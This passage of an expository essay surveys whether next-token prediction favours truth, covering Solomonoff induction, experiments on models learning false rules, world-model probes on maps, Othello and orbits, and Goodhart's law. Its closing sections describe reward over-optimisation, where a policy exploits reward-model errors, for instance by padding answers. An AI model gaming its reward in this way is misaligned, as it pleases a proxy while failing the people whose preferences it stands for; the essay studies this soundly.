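However, the guarantee concerns the process μ, which for a body of text is people writing. If a tenth of those who mention the distance between the two towns put it at 95 km, Solomonoff's predictor will converge on a 10% probability of "95", whatever the road's actual length. A low K(μ) means only that the writers' habits are easy to describe, and a population that always repeats the same false story is easier to describe than one that argues about it.

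A related result comes closer to supporting the argument for compression. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) discusses sequences that are only partly predictable, such as one in which every bit occurs twice in a row (00 11 00 00 11). No program can predict the first bit of each pair, but the second always matches it. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that Solomonoff's predictor eventually learns such a pattern despite the unpredictable bits around it. Correct arithmetic amid otherwise unpredictable chatter would be such a pattern.

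The general guarantee is weak because the bound on the squared errors grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a much better, polynomial bound for patterns that are classification rules with a limited running time. Both results apply to bits that the pattern fixes without exception, so they don't cover correct arithmetic if half the sums in the chatter are wrong.

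### Whether simplicity indicates truth

Solomonoff's method is often presented as a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) describes science itself as the application of the razor, arguing that simple explanations are more likely to predict correctly. If that is right, preferring short descriptions already means preferring true ones, or nearly so.

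"Simple" can mean several things here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* lists fewer kinds of entity, fewer adjustable parameters and fewer extraneous assumptions, among others. A theory can be simple in one of these senses and not in another. Solomonoff's measure, program length, is exact once someone has chosen the computer. Its defenders argue that the choice of computer hardly matters, because any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length.

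Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, accepts the mathematics but rejects most of this interpretation. The translation program has a fixed length for two computers chosen in advance. But someone who sees a particular sequence first can then choose two computers on which its complexity differs by as much as they like. Which of two theories is simpler can therefore depend on the computer.

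Sterkenburg's deeper objection is that the theorem does not depend on simplicity. Its proof needs only that μ has a weight above zero. If that weight is w, the waste is at most −log₂ w bits, whether or not w reflects the length of a program. Infinitely many weights that add up to no more than 1 must nearly all be tiny, but the proof does not determine which candidates should get the large ones. Favouring short programs is a bet on which processes the predictor will learn early, and the theorem does not show that this bet is a good one for the actual world.

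The ideal also cannot be computed, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by calculating its prediction at each step and writing down whichever bit it considered no more likely than the other. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Any predictor that learns every computable sequence must therefore be uncomputable.

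Practical methods can only approximate Solomonoff's predictor, and Sterkenburg shows that any learning program counts as an approximation under some choice of universal computer and running-time limit. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that two computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions, so they lack the guarantee of convergence that made the ideal predictor attractive.

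Neural networks seem to have a built-in bias towards simple functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) examined the functions that a network computes when its parameters are set at random. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones. A function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−complexity), with complexity measured by a standard compression algorithm. If real data are simple in the same way, this bias may help explain why networks generalise. Sterkenburg regards the result as a finding about one particular bias, and the useful question is then which kinds of data suit that bias. The paper on networks discusses his earlier criticism and describes the philosophical question as still open.

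Sterkenburg does defend a more modest razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a separate paper of his that uses statistical learning theory to justify simplicity as a means to an end, without assuming that the truth is simple. Roughly, when there are fewer candidate rules, it is less likely that a bad one will pass every test by luck. A single rule that is wrong in 1% of cases will probably fail at least one of 300 random tests, but someone who tries 1,000 such rules can expect about 50 to pass them all. Limiting the candidates in advance therefore makes a good test result more trustworthy, whatever the world is like. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective* still finds the razor's relevance to decisions obscure, because "simplicity" remains so vague.

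Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober had made another argument of this kind in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994). They drew on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike that corrects for overfitting when someone fits curves to noisy data. Akaike estimated the accuracy of a family of curves on new data as

log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve − k,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. A straight line has two and a ninth-degree polynomial has ten, so the polynomial must raise the log-likelihood by more than 8 to come out ahead. Here the data themselves give a reason to prefer the simpler family. However, the reason concerns predictive accuracy. With few noisy points, a straight line can be the better choice even when the true relation is a curve.

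John Norton, a philosopher of science, disputes that this shows anything about simplicity in general. In *Model Selection*, he argues that there is no universal principle of parsimony and that appeals to simplicity stand in for facts about the case at hand. The Akaike argument works where errors behave like random noise around a curve, and whoever applies it has to know that they do. This fits the example of the sums, where compression can help separate right answers from wrong ones if the wrong ones are scattered, but the text may not show how the wrong ones arose. In a later book on Ockham's razor, Sober himself says it is hard to explain why a theory's simplicity should be relevant to what the world is like.

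### Krestnikov's experiments

Krestnikov tested the argument directly by training small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on problems that each came with one correct and one false solution. The problems in the main corpus cover multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and derivatives. The errors are random in one condition, while in another they follow a consistent false rule for each type of problem, such as computing a × b as a × (b − 1), so that 10 × 5 comes to 40.

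His measure is the share of probability that goes to the correct solution. A program lists every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem, and the share is

P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over the whole list].

Both codes for the sums would score exactly 50%, the mark for copying frequencies.

At 86 million parameters, the share against random errors was 59.0%, with a margin of 0.8 points, and 59.4% on a second corpus. Smaller models, down to 3.5 million parameters, showed no preference on the main corpus. With the coherent false rules, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter on average, since shorter strings tend to get more probability. He found no sign that any of these models filtered out the false rules.

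The 59% is evidence that something in training can favour the truth beyond its frequency in the corpus when errors are scattered, but it does not show that compression is responsible. The shortest code for that corpus would give 50%, so the extra 9 points depart from ideal compression and still need an explanation. Krestnikov says compression motivated the work, but he has not measured it as a mechanism.

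Comparing pairs of solutions exaggerates the effect. The usual test checks whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution, and the same 86-million-parameter models did so 87.4% of the time. But a model that perfectly learned the sums with random errors would give the correct answer a probability of 1/2 and each wrong answer 1/200, so it would win every comparison just by copying frequencies. Calculating the correct solution's share of the probability against only the one wrong solution that actually occurred has the same flaw and gives 77.6%. Measured from 50%, the first figure overstates the effect about fourfold and the second about threefold.

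This problem undermined much of an earlier version of the paper, which relied on pairwise scores. In that version, Krestnikov reported that models with 3.5 million parameters showed a preference for truth, and that it persisted even when wrong solutions outnumbered right ones nine to one. He no longer treats either result as evidence of a preference. With the better measure, he did find an effect at 86 million parameters when each problem had four random wrong solutions and one right one. Copying frequencies would give the correct solution 20%, but it got 36.1%, or 31.4% when he compared only solutions of similar length. That result is based on two training runs.

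In the earlier version, Krestnikov also claimed evidence that compression itself favours true statements. He had given each type of problem several false rules and picked one at random for each problem, which makes the errors harder to describe. Pairwise accuracy rose from 46.6% with one rule to 77.6% with two and 88.3% with ten, as the compression account predicted. But adding rules also spreads the probability of false answers over more strings. When he measured the full share instead, this experiment and another designed to identify the mechanism showed no improvement, and in places a decline. He now reports both as negative controls.

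Pairwise scores are sound when there is only one possible wrong answer, so this criticism does not affect the results for single false rules. When the errors consistently followed one false rule, the models followed whichever solutions were more common. In models with 3.5 million parameters, accuracy was 47.2% when right and wrong solutions were equally common, 27.8% when 60% of the solutions were wrong, and 9.6% when 80% were.

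A larger test used models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. It compared cases where the model could not predict which false answer would appear with cases where it could learn to predict this from the problem. Both were scored against the same list of wrong answers. When the false answer was predictable, the correct share fell from 55% to 43%. This is the paper's best evidence that learnable structure affects the outcome, and not just the number of possible errors.

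This evidence is not conclusive, because the training corpora differed in other ways, and Krestnikov cannot explain why the share fell below 50%. The models also still assigned a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong answer the selector picked. Some of the probability on wrong answers must therefore have gone to ones the selector would not have chosen, which suggests that the models had only partly learned the selector. The models with more than a billion parameters had also completed less than half a pass through their training data.

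One condition was an exception to the pattern: the models still favoured the correct solutions even though the errors followed a single rule. Consistent errors evidently do not always remove this preference, and Krestnikov limits his conclusion accordingly.

If a false rule survives because nothing contradicts it, contradicting it in the training data might help. The earlier version tried this by adding observations to some problems. One line would give the false rule's prediction of 40 items, and the next would report that someone had counted 50. This made almost no difference in models with 3.5 million parameters. The rule a × (b − 1) is always too low by exactly a, so the discrepancy is a regular pattern that a model can learn along with the rule. The model is trained to predict both lines as text, so the count doesn't refute the rule as it would for a person.

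Checks that produced irregular discrepancies worked better. Krestnikov used problems in which an equation is solved and the answer substituted back, or a chain of operations is computed and then undone. A false rule then left a remainder that varied from problem to problem. Pairwise accuracy on these problems was 70.9% at 3.5 million parameters, compared with 44.3% without the checking step. It was 60.5% at 86 million, but he does not treat the drop as a trend, because pairwise scores exaggerate less in larger models. He has not measured the full share for these problems, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a false rule is harder to learn when it has to fit with many other things, as a false claim about physics would have to fit with engineering tables and laboratory reports.

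These results come from a single author, who worked with small models and mostly with formal mathematics, where right and wrong are unusually distinct. He also tested models on Wikipedia paragraphs in which he had replaced names. Models did not favour the original paragraphs over those with consistent replacements, choosing the originals between 45.9% and 48.7% of the time. The measure failed when the replacements were random. Paragraphs with one name had an average of 2,764 possible false versions, and even a model trained only on the unaltered text gave the correct version at most 5.6% of the probability. We therefore still don't know whether models favour true statements over scattered errors in ordinary prose.

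Common misconceptions would be the obvious place to test the compression account. Many people repeat them in the same form, so on this account they should survive training where random slips do not. TruthfulQA, a test compiled in the first years of large language models, consists of questions that people often answer wrongly because of a popular false belief. Krestnikov mentions it only as a possible application, and his experiments do not test whether the account explains how models answer these questions.

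## Accurate predictions from a wrong model

A false rule can survive training on entirely correct data if the data include no case where the rule gives a wrong answer. The formulas y = x and y = x² agree at x = 0 and x = 1, so even a million measurements at those two points cannot distinguish them. At x = 2 the first gives 2 and the second gives 4, so one accurate measurement there is enough to distinguish them. Feedback can separate two models only if someone checks a case where their predictions differ. Philosophers use the term underdetermination for situations where more than one theory fits all the available evidence.

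With noisy measurements, the size of the disagreement matters too. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, each measurement at x adds on average

(f(x) − g(x))² / 2σ²

to the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the correct formula f over its rival g. The two formulas differ by 0.25 at x = 0.5 and by 2 at x = 2, so one measurement at 2 is worth 64 at 0.5.

### Models that tie on the usual test

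*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average time D that a person stays infectious. In the early weeks almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine only this difference, not β and D separately.

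Suppose β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, or β is 0.7 per day and D is 2 days. Infections grow at 0.2 per day in both cases, so the two versions fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, the first version has about 30% of the population infected at once and the second has less than 5%. More early case counts would not help to choose between them, so epidemiologists use other data, such as how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

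D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training such as the starting parameters. On ordinary held-out photographs, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs predicted little or nothing about its accuracy on the pixelated copies.

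The readings from the broken thermometer count against the right model. In an underspecified problem, the right model fits the data as well as its rivals do, and something as arbitrary as the random seed determines which one training produces.

### A street map learned from taxi routes

A model of a real system can also pass the usual tests because they are too easy. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 on a grid 1,000 rows high. Players may drop a disc into any of the seven columns that is not full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

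Their main experiment used Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated routes between them, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. They then trained transformers to predict the next direction. One set of routes used shortest paths, another used shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third used random walks. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

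Vafa and colleagues then measured whether each model represented the city as one consistent map. The compression score measures how well a model allows the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination still ahead. Routes that end in different places should allow different continuations, and distinction recall is the share of those differences that the model reproduces. The researchers also forced detours by replacing the model's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it had assigned the lowest probability.

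| Training routes | Number of routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes when 75% of turns are forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 1.00 | 51% |

The model trained on shortest paths produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours, but only 66% of the time when detours affected 1% of turns and 6% when they affected 10%. Shortest paths leave out most wrong turns, so the training data contained almost no information about how to recover from one.

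The random walks were also the largest training set, so their advantage might come from quantity. The other two sets make this less likely. The routes with simulated traffic contained about 14 times as much text as the plain shortest paths, and the model trained on them was much larger, but the two models' results were about the same.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass above others. They concluded that even this model was far from having learned the real street map.

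In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same kind of model and reached a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's position from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. To check whether the model used this information, they edited the activity so that it encoded a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the turn that led from the new intersection to the destination, which it never did without the edit.

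According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position on it. This happens mostly on long rides that are still far from their destination. Such cases make up 0.1% of the training distribution and 5.4% of the map-drawing test. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. We can therefore learn little about what the model has stored from the strange streets on the reconstructed map, though they are fair evidence that it can't always use that information.

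The reply found little evidence that the models trained on shortest paths had learned the map. With the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position at only 12.7% of intersections for plain shortest paths and 17.1% for shortest paths with traffic. They consider the training data the most important influence on whether a model learns the map.

The training objective also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes training a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. The map reconstructed from the model's routes was visibly closer to the real one. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller models trained on random walks, one with this objective and one without. A probe for the connections between intersections was right 94.8% of the time with the objective and 81.9% without it.

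### Planetary orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on mass and distance. His laws also apply to cannonballs and tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't describe. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained on orbits would also go from predicting them to learning the force that explains them.

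In one study, researchers simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, the model's R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation. The researchers then fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on a small new data set, to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our own solar system. They gave it 1% of the true forces as examples. This task should be easy for a model that had learned Newton's mechanics, but the predicted forces were poor.

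In a larger version of the test, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to find the law of gravity implied by the model's force predictions. The correct law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was right. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. A simple comparison method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

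Orbits contain little information about a planet's mass, since a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun, so no model could work out the full force from orbits alone. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues included two true force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which left only the effect of distance to infer. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

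This experiment is one use of a general method that they call an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extend a few examples in one way and not another. The probe starts with a system whose possible states are known, such as the positions on a game board. The researchers assign each state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on 100 labelled examples, and observe which labels it gives to new cases. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. If the model thinks in terms of the true states, two move sequences that lead to the same state should get the same label, and sequences that lead to different states should often get different ones:

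R-IB = P(same label | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same label | different states).

The published scores are rescaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A transformer that had learned to track movement along a row of five positions scored 0.48 and 0.68, and older recurrent networks did better. For the board game Othello, the scores were 0.70 and 0.62. The Othello model was more likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same legal next moves, which were the only thing about a board that it was trained to predict.

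The Othello scores are hard to interpret, however, because they do not capture a good deal of what the trained model had evidently learned about the board. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, which on its own would suggest that training had taught the model nothing useful about the board. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both models to identify which colour had more discs, the trained one reached 95.6% accuracy and the untrained one 75.4%.

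### Recovering the force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure on orbits partly to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the model represented neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones, and even after training its representations only roughly reflected which bins were close together. Without accurate distances, the model could hardly compute a force that depends on them.

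Liu and colleagues gave their transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up over a long prediction. The model now predicted well, but it had learned Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses. They could read the size and shape of each ellipse from the model's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9).

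They got Newton's description by letting the model see only the last two positions. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is roughly

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse, so the model has to work out the acceleration from the planet's distance and direction from the sun. With this restriction, the R² for the force rose to about 0.999.

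This shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to represent the force, but the researchers already knew the form of Newton's law, which is why they gave the model a memory of two positions and looked for a force inside it. Every sun in their simulation also pulled equally hard. In the earlier study the suns had different masses, and two positions would not be enough to infer how strongly a particular sun pulls.

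The model with the longer memory made better predictions because fitting an ellipse to many points evens out the noise, while a calculation from two points is sensitive to it. Anyone who chose the model that was more accurate on new orbits would therefore choose the one that represented the force less well, and testing on more orbits of the same kind would support the same choice.

### The board behind the moves

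Othello had earlier provided some of the best evidence that a model can recover hidden structure from prediction alone. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small transformer, Othello-GPT, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the list of moves, not the board. The next move it ranked highest was illegal 0.01% of the time. When the training data left out all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the rate on a full set of test games was still only 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

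Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small separate network meant to read a fact from a model's internal activity. At the best layer, the probe was wrong about whether a square was black, white or empty 1.7% of the time, compared with over 25% on an untrained model. They also altered the activity so that the probe would read one disc as the other colour, and found evidence that the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

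A simpler, linear probe misclassified more than 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe works if it is trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples.

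Random games are unusually good training data for this purpose. Which moves are legal depends on the colours of discs all over the board, and random play produces positions that a good player would avoid. A model that loses track of a disc will eventually predict an illegal move, and training will penalise it. When Vafa and colleagues applied their 2024 measures to Li's models, the one trained on random games did well. The one trained on championship games did badly, and failed at once when forced to play moves other than those it ranked highest. But it had learned from only about 112,000 games, so it is hard to tell whether the kind of data or the amount explains the difference.

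### Whether different models converge on the same picture

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input such as a picture or a sentence. They argued that the representations in different models become more alike as the models improve, even when one model works with images and another with text, because all of them are approaching the same statistical model of reality. If they are right, prediction would lead to the truth without anyone designing the right tests.

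The main evidence that models converge comes from neighbour overlap. Researchers take a set of items, such as pictures with captions, and find each item's nearest neighbours in two models. The score is the share of neighbours the two lists have in common, and it is higher for larger and more capable models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls this evidence overwhelming, but adds that researchers do not agree on what the models are converging to.

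Some of the apparent convergence may be an artefact of measurement. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that similarity scores can rise merely because models are larger and because researchers combine the results for many pairs of layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that when they corrected for chance, the trend in measures that compare whole representations largely disappeared, while the trend in neighbour overlap remained. As models get larger, they thus become more alike in which items they place close together, but perhaps not in how they arrange the items overall.

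Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) answer in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the global trend when applied to the best score over all layers. They regard global convergence as an open question.

Shared design also makes models similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that, on one global measure, untrained models were more alike than trained ones (0.864 compared with 0.612). It also found that the models converged most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

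Even models that converged perfectly could still be wrong. Two models trained on reports from the broken thermometer would converge on the same two-degree error. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure produced their observations. Agreement between an image model and a text model is better evidence of accuracy than agreement between two text models, because cameras and writers introduce different errors. But the two models do not provide fully independent evidence if people chose the pictures and wrote the captions.

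### Finding the cases that separate rival models

Sutton's verification principle requires a system to be able to check what it knows. The experiments on maps and orbits suggest that which cases it checks matters more than how many. Millions of efficient taxi routes contain little information about wrong turns, and billions of positions of undisturbed planets do little to make a model learn the force that governs the orbits rather than just their elliptical shape.

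Better test cases can come from distribution shift, a change in conditions between training and use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect eye disease from photographs of the retina, again with different random seeds. The models' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. They recommend such stress tests, which may also compare groups of patients or change only one feature of an input. A related approach trains on data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and looks for relationships that hold in all of them. A model that relies on features specific to one hospital's camera will do badly on data from at least one of the others.

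Waiting for conditions to change can take a long time, and several things may change at once, whereas an intervention changes one thing on purpose. For example, someone could push simulated planets halfway through their orbits. A model that fits one ellipse to all past positions would then make wrong predictions, while a model that computes the force from the current position would need only the new velocity. Training on such cases would penalise the first model, though nobody in these studies has tried it. The random walks through Manhattan did something similar by sending the taxi down streets that no sensible route would include.

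An experimenter can go further and choose the case on which the rival models disagree most, as with the measurement at x = 2. If nobody knows what the rivals are, training several models with different seeds can help find them. Pairs of the 50 image classifiers disagreed on 51% of images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual settings, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Disagreement shows which images are worth labeling by hand, but it cannot reveal an error that all the models share.

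No finite set of cases eliminates every rival model. If the measurement at x = 2 gives 2, it rules out y = x², but y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) also passes through the points at x = 0, 1 and 2. That formula gives 9 at x = 3, where y = x gives 3. Until someone measures at x = 3, the only reason to prefer the straight line is the learner's prior.

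## Proxies that part from what they measure

A measurement at x = 3 can settle the choice between two formulas only if the instrument measures the right quantity. That quantity is often hard to measure, so people use a proxy. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, and AI developers use a program's rating of an answer as a proxy for a reader's opinion of it. A proxy usually tracks its target fairly well at first, which is why people adopt it. The gap between the two can later widen, which is called proxy drift.

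Optimisation pressure is one cause of drift between a proxy and its target. Selecting or training for a high proxy value also favours whatever raises the proxy without raising the target. If a resort earns more on days when its weather station reports 25 °C, the manager may move the thermometer next to a chimney. The other cause is a change in the world, which can happen without any such pressure. For example, a thermometer's error may grow by a tenth of a degree each month.

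### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a pattern in past statistics tends to break down when policymakers try to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people tend to treat as one under this name.

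In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for the proxy selects for both the goal and the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship between a proxy and its target no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low above its design limit, which changes the relationship between measured wind and storm damage. The same thing happens when a simple formula leaves out terms that are small in ordinary cases but matter in the extreme cases that selection finds.

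In the causal variant, an intervention separates the proxy from what it measures. Building many windmills in a windy area may slow the wind there enough to spoil the forecast used to choose the site. A more blatant case is a teacher who raises the marks in the register without changing what anyone has learned.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Donald Campbell stated a general version, now called Campbell's law, which says that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it.

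*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful and that the regressional one does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair, because the relationship between proxy and goal does not collapse in the regressional case. Height predicts skill across all the candidates exactly as well after the selection as before. The case is still worth working through because it shows how much loss to expect from noise alone.

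### The best of a thousand candidates

Suppose each of 1,000 candidates has a true quality V, and a test adds an error X to give the score U = V + X. Both V and X come independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected quality of a candidate with score u is then

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = u / 2.

Suppose each of 1,000 candidates gets a score that is the sum of quality and luck, both drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of 1,000 draws from that curve averages about 3.24. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the top score averages 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. On average, half of that is luck, so the winner's expected quality is about 2.3.

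The test still works reasonably well. A candidate picked at random would average 0, and a judge who could see V directly would get 3.24. With a million candidates, the top score rises to about 6.9 and that candidate's quality to 3.4, so the choice improves even as the gap between score and quality widens. Anyone who knows the two variances can halve the score in advance to avoid expecting too much, but halving every score doesn't change the ranking or the choice.

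All of this depends on how the error is distributed. If quality and error both follow bell curves, a total of 10 is most likely to be 5 from quality and 5 from error, because a single 10 is far rarer than a pair of 5s. Suppose instead that the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. On average, one candidate in 100 then has an error above 10, but only about one in 3.5 million has a quality above 5. So nearly everyone who scores above 10 has ordinary quality and a huge error. Their average quality is about 0.2, and the average is about 0.02 among those who score above 100. If the error had followed a bell curve, the average quality of those who score above 10 would be a little over 5.

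An error like this is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result for errors that are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality's. As the selection threshold rises, the average quality of the candidates above it returns to the population average, so in the limit selection does not improve average quality.

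Kwa and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. They usually subtract a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the original one. They hope that a model that stays close to the original will write the kind of answer that the reward model judges accurately.

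If the rewards are heavy-tailed, the penalty may fail to stop this. For example, if rewards exceed x with probability 1/x², a new model could behave like the original except that once in 100,000 answers it gives one with a reward above a million. Its average reward would rise by more than 10, and the entire gain may be error. Its divergence from the original would be only about 0.00015 nats (the unit for divergences in natural logarithms), so even a severe penalty would subtract little from its score. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true quality of the best policy without limit.

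Kwa and colleagues also checked two openly available reward models for heavy tails. The scores of 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly bell-shaped. A search for strings with unusually high scores found some, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write them. Using the highest-scoring string in 1% of answers would add over 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the reward by about 0.02. So heavy tails are probably not what causes such models to fail at present, although the researchers warn that real errors are unlikely to be independent of quality.

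El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising a measure too much is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In their analysis, which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. If the error is independent of quality, as in the examples above, harm is impossible, because a better candidate always has at least as good a chance of passing the threshold as a worse one. A proxy can do harm only if its errors tend to favour worse candidates, as when a reward model overrates padded answers.

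### Over-optimised reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models of the GPT-3 generation. They needed more preference judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

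They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. As a measure of how far either method had moved from the original model, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the best of 1,000 answers is at d ≈ 2.4. The gain in gold score followed two curves:

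best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between the methods. In both curves, the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. With best-of-n, the gain in gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions at n up to 60,000.

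Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping training early did, though the researchers suspected this result depended on their settings.

Noise alone cannot explain the fall in quality, because in the regressional case expected quality keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model may learn from answers of ordinary length that longer ones are better, then keep favouring length well after it stops helping.

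The gold model is itself a stand-in for people. The experiment therefore measures how far one model's opinion departs from another's, and it leaves out the cases where human raters prefer an answer that only looks right. But it does suggest what fresh feedback could do. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model on new labels at each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the second formula gives an extra gain of

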